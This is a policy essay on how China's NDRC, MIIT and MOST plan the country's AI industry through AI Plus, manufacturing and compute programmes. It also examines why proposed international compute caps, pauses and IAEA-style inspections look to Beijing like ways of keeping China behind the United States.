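# China's industrial and science ministries and international limits on AI

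## The three ministries and the kinds of international limit under discussion

China's National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) plan the country's artificial intelligence industry, fund its large research projects and spread the technology through factories and public services. Their work on AI is mostly about growth. Since 2023, scientists, AI companies, the UN secretary-general and some governments have proposed international rules to monitor, restrict or halt the development of the most powerful systems. Few of these rules would work without China, because most of that development happens in China and the United States.

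### What each body does

The NDRC is China's economic planning agency. Until 2023 its work on AI was mainly in computing infrastructure, first through a project called "Eastern Data, Western Compute" and later through an integrated national computing network. Its role expanded after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that the gap with the United States alarmed China's leaders, who had cracked down on technology companies from 2020 to 2022 and now wanted to encourage them. They apparently gave the NDRC the job of coordinating AI policy across the ministries, but never announced it. Sheehan has heard that an NDRC vice-chair runs a working group of several agencies, but he could not confirm this and does not know how well the coordination works. It is on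 the public record that the NDRC has been listed second among the signatories of key AI regulations since mid-2023, and that it leads the work on AI Plus, the plan to spread AI through nearly every industry by 2035 set out in the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025).

MIIT oversees AI in industry, broadly defined. It was the lead author of the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, ahead of the NDRC and the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Much of MIIT's influence is technical. Institutes under the ministry write industry standards and test, evaluate and certify products, and its science and technology department drafted the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), a plan for China's national AI standards. The ministry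 also co-signs the CAC's AI regulations and does much of the technical work behind them.

MOST used to be the centre of AI policy. It led the implementation of the State Council's 2017 plan for AI, which it probably also wrote. In March 2023 China's parliament passed a reorganisation plan, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated as *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023). The plan created a Central Science and Technology Commission inside the Communist Party and made MOST its executive office. According to the summary in People's Daily, the Party newspaper, *重新组建科学技术部* (2023), MIIT took over MOST's planning for high-tech industries and its guidance of science parks, and the NDRC took over part of its planning of technology for social development. MOST kept strategic planning, basic research, national laboratories and the major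 national science projects.

CSET's editors described the result as a weakened ministry. Sheehan's contacts in China compare it to the White House office that advises the American president on science, though MOST is more directly involved in allocating research money. Both descriptions fit, because the ministry lost tasks and moved closer to the top leadership. State Councillor Xiao Jie, who presented the reform to lawmakers, justified it by citing competition in science and "external containment and suppression", according to the English-language website of China's State Council. MOST also has a role in controlling technology exports. In October 2026, it and the commerce ministry released a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them in AI, according to The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry* (2026).

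Other bodies handle most AI regulation and diplomacy. The CAC writes and enforces most of China's binding AI rules, which cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content. It also runs the registration and testing that models must go through before release. The foreign ministry represents China abroad, and the head of its arms control department holds the title of coordinator for AI affairs. The ministry led the Chinese delegation, which included the NDRC, MIIT, MOST and the CAC, at the first talks on AI between Chinese and American officials, in Geneva in May 2024.

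The State Council, the executive branch of the government, oversees all of them, and the Party oversees the State Council. The State Council issued the big AI plans of 2017 and 2025, while the ministries, the NDRC and the CAC issue nearly all the regulations. According to Sheehan, the real power lies with the Party, which works through committees inside each ministry and through central commissions that set the direction for a whole field. The CAC serves as the office of the cyberspace commission, and MOST plays a similar role for the science and technology commission.

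The bodies also answer to different leaders. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice-premier, oversees the NDRC and chairs the commission that MOST serves. Another vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, oversees MIIT. Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, chairs the commission above the CAC. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) attributes this arrangement to Xi, who has balanced the portfolios of senior leaders instead of placing AI under a single chain of command. According to the same paper, no Chinese agency has both the skill to judge the risks of the most advanced models and authority over all the fields they affect. China's closest equivalent to an AI safety institute is an association of existing institutes. Sheehan has heard that it sits under the NDRC, which is in charge of spreading the use of AI.

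### One word for safety and security

The word *anquan* (安全) means both safety, or protection from accidental harm, and security, or protection from deliberate harm, which is a problem for anyone reading these bodies' documents in translation. CSET's translation of the *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* uses "safety", "security" or both, depending on the passage. In English, "AI safety" often means keeping a powerful system from causing a disaster. In a Chinese official text, *anquan* may refer to that, or to censorship, hacking or the supply of chips.

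Current documents contain all of these uses. Sheehan explains that the CAC uses "content security" in a political sense, to mean that AI must not upset the existing controls on what people read online. Bodies under the CAC published an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2025 that covers much more, including the loss of human control over AI. The manufacturing plan sets a 2027 target of "secure and reliable supply" of core AI technologies, where "secure" refers to industrial independence.

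In December 2026, Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said that countries should work together so that AI "remains safe, reliable and under control", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). The standard Chinese formula behind her phrase opens with the same two words as the supply target, *anquan* and *kekao* (reliable). But Mao was talking about how AI systems behave, while the target in the manufacturing plan is about who makes the parts. A ministry's frequent use of *anquan* is therefore weak evidence that its officials fear advanced AI, and a reader has to check each time what they want to protect and from what.

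### Compute and four kinds of limit

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. A training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. The total is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each one performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and that of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much.

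Regulators focus on compute because it is visible. Training on this scale takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, and many steps of the chip supply chain have only one to three companies. A model's abilities are harder to regulate directly because developers often discover them only after training the model, or even after releasing it, so governments use compute as a stand-in. It is an imperfect one, because better algorithms and data keep increasing what a developer can get from the same amount of computation.

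Public debate often runs together four instruments that would affect a developer very differently.

A reporting threshold requires a developer to notify the government when a training run passes a set size and, in most versions, to share the results of safety tests, but it does not forbid the run. Belfield found in 2024 that 10²⁶ FLOP was becoming the standard threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order used it, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Belfield also counted a draft for a Chinese AI law among the texts that tie official scrutiny to compute. Belfield expects that regulators might move from requiring notification to requiring prior approval, and then refuse a run if they were not satisfied that its risks were low.

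A compute cap is a binding ceiling on the computing power that a training run, a company or a country may use. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt the race to superhuman AI, has published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. This ceiling is a hundredth of the 10²⁶ reporting line, and some existing models exceeded it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the treaty would ban a new run of that size. The draft also restricts some research, because developers could otherwise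 make up for the missing compute with better algorithms.

A capability limit is a binding ban on building systems that can do certain things or that pass a set level of ability, however much compute they need. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every mental task. The ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Such a ban is hard to enforce because nobody can measure a system's abilities before it exists. Scher and colleagues present their treaty as a practical form of this ban, with the compute cap as its main tool. A red line is narrower and rules out one specific act or ability, such as a system copying itself without human approval.

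A temporary pause stops development for a time but sets no level, so each developer halts wherever it is. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, said a pause would require several major AI companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify (CNA, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, 2026). In December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported a verifiable global pause that included China but thought it very unlikely. A temporary pause could still last a long time. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would lapse once people could build superintelligence safely, which they allow might take decades.

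### What an IAEA-style agency would inspect

Any of these limits needs someone to check that countries comply. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (September 2026) argues that arms control for AI will fail without verification, just as nuclear disarmament would. Many proposals use the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitor nuclear material and facilities, as a model. Academics, companies, the Pope and the UN secretary-general suggested an equivalent for AI in 2023, and the idea came back strongly in September 2026. A candidate for UN secretary-general called for rules like those on nuclear weapons, according to an AFP report in Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international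 oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

Like the IAEA, Belfield's version would write safety standards, monitor and inspect, and promote research and share the benefits. Its inspectors would examine large data centres and the training runs inside them. They could begin with documents, comparing what companies had promised to publish with what they did publish and with the findings of outside testers. Remote checks could follow. In one scheme Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late response may mean the chip is being used for an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work. Finally, inspectors would visit the sites to test the AI systems and look for signs of tampering with the chips.

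Scher and colleagues propose far more intrusive checks. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and any cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100s, or the equivalent, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to many organizations besides the largest companies.

Critics of the nuclear comparison say that governments do not agree on the dangers of AI as they did on nuclear dangers in 1957, and that inspectors cannot count software as they count uranium. Belfield has a good answer to the second objection, which is that training a model takes expensive equipment and enormous amounts of power, even though the finished model is intangible. This holds only while advanced training stays large and concentrated, and Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the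 case. On the first objection, Belfield replies that tests of new models will supply evidence of the risks, but governments could still interpret that evidence differently.

An agency of this kind need not enforce a ceiling. The one Belfield proposes would both promote and police advanced AI, and it could administer a reporting threshold as well as a cap. Robert Trager and colleagues have proposed a lighter body that would certify each country's regulatory system and leave individual companies and data centres to national authorities. Under Belfield's plan, only countries with certified rules could import the most advanced chips. The agreement would build on the American export controls that already restrict sales of such chips to China. Belfield's wider plan includes a joint project, led by the United States with its allies, to build the most advanced models.

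### The question for China

A reporting threshold would mean some extra administration for officials whose job is to promote growth. A compute cap would restrict the computing capacity that the NDRC has spent years helping to build. A capability limit or a pause could stop research that MOST funds and delay the models that MIIT wants in factories. All three bodies therefore have a reason to dislike a ceiling on AI, apart from the question of whether it would leave China permanently behind the United States.

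But ministries other than these three gave China's best-known replies in 2026. In September Amodei published an essay that urged the AI industry to slow down and asked Washington not to sell powerful chips to China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports the commerce ministry's reply. When Amodei spoke of a global pause in December, the reply came from the foreign ministry, which Asia Society points out lacks the rank to direct the NDRC or MIIT. Why does a ceiling look unacceptable to the bodies that run China's AI programme, and does their view decide what China will agree to?

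## What the ministries want from AI: self-reliance and AI Plus

The current programme goes back to a speech Xi Jinping gave on 25 April 2025, when the Politburo, the roughly two dozen leaders at the top of the Communist Party, held its first study session on AI since 2018. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi told the members to "face disparities head-on" and to concentrate on mastering high-end chips and foundational software, meaning the operating systems and programming tools that other software depends on. The goal was an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software, one that China could maintain and improve without foreign suppliers. Xi also wanted AI work to be "strongly oriented toward applications". Nearly everything the ministries have published on AI since then concerns self-reliance or applications.

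### The "new national system"

Xi wanted China to pursue these goals through the *xinxing juguo tizhi* (新型举国体制), or "new national system". Xinhua translates this as the "new system for mobilizing the resources nationwide" in its English report *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025). The state picks a goal and steers money, laboratories and companies towards it. The older version dates from the planned economy, when China had no large private companies to enlist. Official sources have credited the system with China's progress in vaccines, semiconductors and lunar exploration, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’*.

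On 3 June 2025 MIIT's minister, Li Lecheng, held a meeting to turn Xi's instructions into tasks. According to the summary published by Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, the ministry would strengthen the supply of computing power, plan the development of general-purpose and industry models together, make software and chips work with each other, and build industrial datasets. It would also get large models into key manufacturing industries, write standards and support open-source communities. Jamestown adds that the meeting covered deepfake detection, ethics rules and the oversight of technological risks.

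Jamestown describes this as "mobilization over market" and expects private companies such as DeepSeek to take on semi-public duties, including sharing data. There is some evidence for this view, since a 2025 government plan requires firms that join major state projects to contribute intellectual property to national pools. But at its meeting, MIIT spoke of an "effective market" alongside an active government, and the manufacturing plan that followed describes its approach as "market-led". The ministry clearly wants to steer AI companies, but these texts are weaker evidence that it wants to run them.

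Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang returned to the theme of self-reliance at the Digital China Summit in April 2026. He argued that the AI sector must be able to withstand outside pressure and attempts at suppression, according to Digital Watch's *China pushes AI self-reliance while expanding global cooperation*. He also called for international cooperation on computing power, data and talent, and for AI to remain under human control. Self-reliance in this sense is compatible with trade. Chinese officials want to be sure the country could manage if a foreign supplier stopped selling.

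### AI Plus

The AI Plus programme's main text is a set of "opinions", meaning instructions to lower levels of government, that the State Council issued to every province and ministry in August 2025. Local governments and companies had already been attaching the label "AI+" to transport, health and security products for years, as the Jamestown Foundation's *‘AI +’ Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation* recounts. The label entered the central government's annual work report in 2024.

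AI Plus covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. In science, the State Council wants AI to speed up discovery and change how philosophers and social scientists do research. Industry extends to services and farming, including crop breeding and agricultural drones. Consumption covers AI phones, cars, robots and household devices, while livelihoods covers jobs, schools, health care and companionship for the elderly. Under governance, officials are to use AI for city management, government paperwork, disaster prevention and "maintaining and shaping national security".

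The targets come in three stages. By 2027 new smart devices and agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) should have a penetration rate above 70 per cent. By 2030 the rate should exceed 90 per cent, and the "intelligent economy" should be a major source of growth. By 2035 China should have fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and society. The State Council does not define penetration or explain how one percentage can cover both telephones and software, so officials will have considerable freedom to decide whether China has met the target. No stage sets a target for the capability of Chinese models or a date for overtaking the United States.

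The opinions also list what the six fields will need, including research into new model designs, more data, AI chips, very large computing clusters, open-source software, trained people and patient investors.

The passage on global cooperation treats AI as an "international public good". China would share open-source technology, help countries of the Global South build their own AI, and support the United Nations as the main channel for governing it. Countries would jointly assess and respond to "AI application risks". That phrase refers to dangers from how people use AI, whereas the proposals for a ceiling concern the danger of building it.

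AI Plus has since moved into the most senior planning documents. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, includes a promise to "deepen and expand" it to bring about a "revolutionary leap" in productivity. Yang Jianlei, a computer scientist at Beihang University, quotes this passage in *Hongqi Wengao*, a Party theory journal, and also cites the plan's instruction to build new infrastructure "moderately ahead" of need.

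On 9 October 2026 the Party leadership and the State Council issued opinions on "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for growth from new technology. According to National Business Daily, they called for AI Plus to proceed "comprehensively" and for a stronger supply of computing power, algorithms and data. A week later Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council meeting on the plan's progress. Xinhua's official summary lists China's strengths as a complete industrial system, many places to use AI, and engineering skill, and concludes that practical use should drive innovation.

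In November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, explained how the commission would do this. It would first look for uses of AI in work that is dangerous, dirty, tiring, tedious or difficult, such as mining, work at height and disaster relief. It would then build national pilot bases for whole industries, including energy, transport and health care, where companies could share computing power, models and data. Finally, it would write more detailed plans for key industries, Yicai reported.

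### AI in manufacturing

MIIT and seven other bodies, but not MOST, published the "AI + Manufacturing" opinions in January 2026. In CSET's translation, the first goals for 2027 are a secure and reliable supply of core AI technologies and an AI industry that ranks among the world's best in scale and ability to serve other industries. The goals also include three to five general-purpose models in deep use in manufacturing, 1,000 industrial agents, 100 high-quality industrial datasets, 500 typical applications and 1,000 benchmark enterprises for others to copy. The opinions also call for two or three globally influential companies, each with an ecosystem of other firms around it.

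The appendices give examples of how officials want industry to use AI. Steelmakers would use models to predict product quality and trace defects to their source. Shipyards would automate cutting, welding and spraying. Textile mills would monitor yarn tension and repair blemishes automatically, and drug companies would use AI to screen candidate molecules. Many of these tasks require a small, reliable model specialized in one process, and officials explicitly request such models in the opinions, alongside large ones.

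Wei Wei, the director of MIIT's science and technology department, reported on the first year in October 2026. According to *工信部：2025年我国人工智能核心产业规模超1.2万亿元* (Tian, 2026), the ministry had put together more than 500 datasets, five times the target, but had promoted only a little over 100 industrial agents, about a tenth of the number it wants by 2027. It had published 285 typical applications and identified more than 1,000 promising ones in 20 industries. More than 30 per cent of larger manufacturers were using AI in some form. MIIT may not be counting exactly what the targets describe, but on these figures it has found collecting data much easier than producing agents for factories.

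Much of the use is shallow. Nearly half of all "AI Plus" applications were still at the pilot stage, according to statistics Yicai cited in October. Jamestown's history of the label quotes a Zhejiang University professor who in early 2025 called existing efforts "superficial". It also lists obstacles that a central plan cannot easily remove: local governments are short of money, venture capital is weak, and fitting AI into an existing business takes a lot of work.

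The state is also investing directly. Wei said in October that the 60-billion-yuan (about $9 billion) National AI Industry Investment Fund had backed a number of good projects. Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) found three direct investments on the public record, all in leading model developers. The fund put about 980 million yuan into DeepSeek's first outside financing round, for a stake of roughly 0.3 per cent at the round's valuation of 350 billion yuan. It paid 1.4 billion yuan for 1.14 per cent of the Chinese business of Kling AI, which makes video models. It also joined a round that valued Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, at $35 billion.

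Stakes this small give the state little control as a shareholder, although they signal official approval. MIIT talks mostly about applying AI in places such as steel mills and car plants, but the fund's disclosed direct investments are in companies that train large models, the ones an international ceiling would affect most. The two known amounts total only about 4 per cent of the fund, so the rest of its portfolio may be different.

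### Computing networks and chokepoint technologies

The NDRC's "Eastern Data, Western Compute" project encourages companies to put data centres in western China, where land and electricity are cheap, and to serve the crowded eastern cities from there. In its opinions, the State Council builds on the project and asks for closer coordination of data, computing, electricity and networks. By October 2026 the national network had eight hubs, ten clusters of data centres and three areas for planning computing and power supply together, according to Yicai.

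MIIT plans the telecommunications side and publishes the totals. National Business Daily reported from a press conference that China's "intelligent compute", meaning capacity designed for AI, had more than doubled in a year to 2,592 exaFLOPS (about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations per second) at the end of September 2026. In its five-year plan for the sector, MIIT expects capacity to grow by more than five times between 2025 and 2030. The ministry is also building what it calls "compute supermarkets", according to Science and Technology Daily.

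Chinese officials call a technology that foreigners could cut off a "chokepoint", or *qia bozi* (卡脖子), literally a hand around the neck. In AI, the obvious chokepoint is the high-end chip used to train large models. Yang writes in *Hongqi Wengao* that China has still not fundamentally ended its dependence on others for these chips, that its own hardware and software do not yet form a complete system, and that foreign technology giants lead the main deep learning frameworks. Yang worries more about China's habit of following others. Chinese engineers are good at improving approaches that others pioneered, but most of the central theories and breakthroughs have come from the West.

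MOST's part of the programme is mainly this early research, which it kept in the 2023 reorganisation. The State Council's opinions call for work on basic AI theory, several technical paths at once and new model architectures. They do not assign this work to MOST by name, and the ministry is much less visible in the AI Plus documents than the NDRC or MIIT. MIIT's role also overlaps with MOST's, since it supports research on training chips. The China Securities Journal reported that Xin Guobin, an MIIT vice-minister, said in August 2026 that the ministry would also pursue brain-inspired intelligence and world models. World models are AI systems that learn how an environment behaves so that they can predict what will happen in it.

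### Growth, jobs and foreign chips

For MIIT, AI matters because industry matters. Li Lecheng told reporters in March 2026 that industry had produced 41.7 trillion yuan of added value in 2025 and accounted for 35 per cent of China's economic growth, China Electronics News reported. The share was still about 35 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. If AI made factories even slightly more productive, the effect on the national economy could be larger than that of the AI industry itself, whose size MIIT puts at 1.2 trillion yuan. (That figure and the one for industry measure different things, so they give only a rough sense of scale.)

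The AI industry still grew by 40 per cent in 2025, according to MIIT's research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. In the institute's breakdown, published by China Daily (2026), applications made up 55 per cent of the industry and grew by 22 per cent, while the foundational segment, which supplies the infrastructure, made up 38 per cent and grew by 59 per cent. Despite the talk of putting applications first, infrastructure grew much faster, and a limit on computing power would restrict it.

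The National Bureau of Statistics made a broader claim in October 2026, crediting AI Plus with helping industry, services, consumption, investment and exports. Its evidence, as National Business Daily reported it, included a 58.7 per cent rise in investment in electronic circuit manufacturing and a 70 per cent rise in exports of electronic components. Factories making digital products accounted for more than a third of the growth of larger industrial firms. These figures show a boom in electronics, and AI demand at home and abroad has surely contributed to it. But they do not isolate the effect of AI Plus, and China would have sold many of these components without the programme.

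The official case is more cautious on jobs. The State Council wants AI to create new occupations and to fill positions that are dangerous or short of workers. It also asks officials to assess the risks to employment and to steer innovation towards areas that could create many jobs, which suggests that it expects losses as well. The results Wei listed in October cover factories, devices, companies and datasets, but not how many people had gained or lost work because of AI.

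Dependence on foreign chips also makes AI a development question, because a ministry cannot safely plan to put AI into 90 per cent of devices, or into every branch of manufacturing, if another government can interrupt the supply of hardware. American export controls have already done so in part. The manufacturing opinions therefore begin their list of tasks with computing power and training chips. According to Xinhua, MIIT's chief engineer, Wang Weiming, said in October 2026 that domestic chips and Chinese models were working together better, but he gave no measure of the improvement.

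### How much weight safety gets

Every major text in the programme mentions safety, usually near the end. One of the six paragraphs in Xinhua's account of Xi's speech to the Politburo is about risk. Xi said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges", and asked for laws, technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The State Council's AI Plus opinions also call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and list security last among eight supporting tasks. They name risks from opaque models, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and algorithmic bias. Two of the 21 numbered tasks in the manufacturing opinions are about safety, and they mostly concern deepfakes, stolen or corrupted data, attacks on algorithms, and unreliable output.

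Chinese plans on any subject tend to put safeguards near the end, so their position is weak evidence of what officials care about, and their content is more useful. The State Council asks for an "inclusive and prudent" approach, which in Chinese regulation means giving a new industry room to grow and supervising it more strictly where the risk is higher. None of the three texts sets a level of ability or a size of training run at which a developer should stop.

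There are signs of wider concern in 2026. The MIIT plans that Xin Guobin set out in August included research on "value alignment", or getting AI systems to act on human values and intentions, and Xin said that AI should truly be "used by people and controlled by people". This comes closer than the earlier texts to the fears behind the international proposals. Alignment was one item in a list that also included a database of product vulnerabilities and better detection of deepfakes, and the list came after Xin's plans for chips, applications and open-source software. The October opinions on productive forces again called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and officials were told at Li Qiang's meeting to "hold the bottom line" on AI safety.

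MIIT gives safety less room when it reports results. In October, Wei's only safety item was a set of rules for ethics reviews, listed at the end of the last of five groups of achievements. Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026), which reports on a speech Wei gave in December, covers chips, algorithms, frontier research, applications and investment but doesn't mention safety. Xinhua may have left out parts of the speech, and Wei was speaking at an industry conference.

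### What a ceiling would hit first

The ministries wrote these documents to promote an industry, and the main AI Plus and manufacturing texts do not discuss international limits. Any conflict with a ceiling is therefore inferred from the targets, and how serious it is depends on what the ceiling restricts.

| Goal in the programme | Limit most likely to obstruct it |
|---|---|
| AI computing capacity to grow by more than five times from 2025 to 2030 | A cap on a country's total compute |
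| High-end training chips and very large computing clusters | A cap on the size of a training run, which would remove much of the reason to build them |
| Research on world models and brain-inspired intelligence | A capability limit, or restrictions on research |
| Smart devices and agents at over 90 per cent penetration by 2030 | A cap on total compute, because running so many systems takes a lot of it |
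| Industrial datasets, typical applications and benchmark enterprises | Little direct effect from any of these |

A cap on national computing power would contradict MIIT's five-year plan and make part of the NDRC's network pointless. It would also slow the spread of AI, since AI agents in factories use computing power for every task.

A cap on single training runs would have different effects. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which all of China's AI chips together could perform in under seven minutes at their rated speed. Nearly all of the chips' capacity would thus remain available for running existing models and training smaller ones, provided that China accepted inspectors in its data centres and the draft's other controls on chips. The cap would hurt the companies at the front of the field, including those the national AI fund has invested in,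 and the engineers working on chips and clusters for the largest runs.

Some Chinese advisers already argue against putting too much into those runs. Pan Helin, an economist on one of MIIT's expert committees, told National Business Daily in October 2026 that China should not become absorbed in pure theory and a race for ever larger models, and should put its limited resources into uses that bring quick returns. Yang warns against "large-model worship" and prefers small, specialised models that make better use of computing power. Neither speaks for a ministry, and neither was arguing for an international limit. But if China followed their advice, it would have less to lose from a cap on training runs than it does under the official programme, which aims both to put AI to practical use and to lead in the largest models. Under that programme, factories are expected to generate problems and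 data that improve the models, and better models are expected to find more uses in factories. A strict cap would let factories go on adopting AI, but developers could not use what they learned there to build larger models.

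## Why a slowdown or a cap looks like a way to keep China behind

A cap would obstruct the ministries' plans even if China led the world in AI. But China is behind, and Chinese commentators have focused on that. They argue that limits that took effect now would keep the United States ahead (the "freeze argument").

Nobody seems to have set out in one place the whole argument that a slowdown or a cap would keep China behind. Its strongest version has five premises: China has less compute than the United States; a cap would preserve the positions that countries hold when it begins; the United States already restricts China's chips and would help to write the rules; inspections would expose more about the weaker side; and a poorer country has more growth to lose. Chinese scholars and newspapers have stated some of these premises. The plainest statements of the others come from Americans who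 want their country to stay ahead.

### Less compute, and a ceiling that keeps it that way

The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, according to Parrack's *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (2026), written for the research group Forethought. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes Chinese laboratories' shortage of compute to American export controls and a lack of capital. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese AI companies, plans to invest just over $53 billion over three years, while the biggest American companies now invest more than that in one year. Chinese writers also accept that China is behind in compute. Yang Jianlei, writing in the Party journal *Hongqi Wengao*, admits that China still depends on others for high-end chips.

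China is much closer to the United States in models than in computing capacity. Brookings puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind the best American ones. The difference between the two gaps matters a great deal to the freeze argument, because a limit could hold back models, chips or both.

The clearest Chinese statement that a limit would preserve the gap comes from Xin Qiang, deputy director of Fudan University's Center for American Studies. Xin argued that AI governance should not become a tool for locking in existing technological advantages or constraining other countries' development. Xin is an academic and was speaking to Global Times, a state newspaper that belongs to People's Daily. The newspaper paraphrased the remark in Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026). Salib, an American legal scholar, argues in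 *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place.

How a cap would keep China behind depends on what it limits. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post, proposes that the two countries agree on how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build, leaving existing ones alone. If the United States starts with nine units of capacity and China with one, and each may add one more, the ratio falls from 9:1 to 5:1, but the American lead is still eight units, and China cannot reduce it while the agreement lasts. A gigawatt also supports more computing in a data centre full of Nvidia's best chips than in one full of Chinese chips, and the agreement would ration electricity, which China can supply more easily than advanced chips.

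Parrack's article could support an even stronger version of this argument, although it is about American national security and doesn't argue on China's behalf. Parrack uses "pacing" to mean running the most advanced research below its maximum speed, for instance by capping the compute that laboratories spend on it, while continuing to deploy AI. Parrack argues that the United States can accept this because its real advantage is a lead of several years in compute, whereas it leads in research by only a few months. A Chinese official could use the same reasoning to object that pacing would slow research, where China is close behind, while leaving the much larger American lead in compute untouched. With nine times the compute, American companies could also run far more copies of whatever models the rules allowed.

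Whether a ceiling would keep China behind depends on how low it is set, because a low enough limit on training runs would restrict American companies first.

### Export controls as a reason for distrust

For China, American rules on AI hardware have mostly meant being denied it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces an American "choke point" effort to October 2022, when Washington restricted sales of advanced chips, the machines that make them and parts for supercomputers. The Review calls the controls "unilateral but extraterritorial" because they applied outside the United States and drew in Japan and the Netherlands against their wishes. Both countries still resist some of the terms. The Biden administration later designed the AI Diffusion Framework to stop Chinese companies and researchers from getting the restricted hardware anywhere in the world, but the Trump administration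 dropped it.

The Review points out that the framework, like the earlier controls, was based on the case for governing AI through compute. Proposals for an international cap start from the same case. The features that make advanced chips easy to count also allow a government that controls the supply chain to withhold them. A Chinese official who hears that compute is a convenient place to regulate AI has already seen one government use it that way, with China as the target.

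American guidance on Huawei's chips added to the distrust in May 2025. On 12 May Chinese and American negotiators issued a joint statement in Geneva that promised a long-term and mutually beneficial trade relationship. A day later the US Department of Commerce issued guidance that Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, fell under American export controls and that nobody in any country should use them, according to China Daily's editorial *All countries have right to develop AI* (2025). China's commerce ministry, which is not one of the three ministries that run the AI programme, called this "unilateral bullying and protectionism" and warned that anyone who helped to enforce the guidance could face liability under Chinese law. China Daily, which is state media, went further, accusing Washington of "saying one thing and doing another" and asserting that every economy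 has a right to plan its own development in AI.

American supporters of the controls say openly that the aim is to keep China behind. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate on behalf of Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Communist Party close the gap. In May 2026 Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028 and said America's task was largely to avoid squandering its advantage. It said Washington should close the loopholes in chip exports and in cloud access, the rental of computing power over the internet. In the good scenario, as summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, the United States holds a lead of 12 to 24 months and democracies shape the norms for AI.

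These documents are the best evidence for the premise about who would write the rules. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI partly because the countries that lead can shape the rules and norms. Belfield's plan for an inspection agency also supports the premise, since the agency would build on American export controls. But under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, China would lead the coalition jointly with the United States, so the premise fits some proposals for an international limit much better than others.

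### Inspection and lost growth

In press accounts of the September and December 2026 exchanges, none of the Chinese speakers raised the premise about inspection, but the reasoning is easy to infer. To verify a compute cap, inspectors would have to know how many chips a country had, what kind they were and where they were. In China, that inventory would show how good the domestic chips were and how many foreign ones had arrived despite the controls. Stan reports that Amodei's September essay called for a US crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. An inventory made for a safety treaty would be very useful to the officials carrying that out. American companies do not have this worry, because no other government can cut off their supply of advanced chips.

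But Chinese inspectors would enter American data centres too, and the country that is behind usually has more to learn from a visit. Remote checks like those Belfield describes would also limit what either side revealed. The premise is strongest when applied to a one-sided scheme, or one whose inspectors report to Washington.

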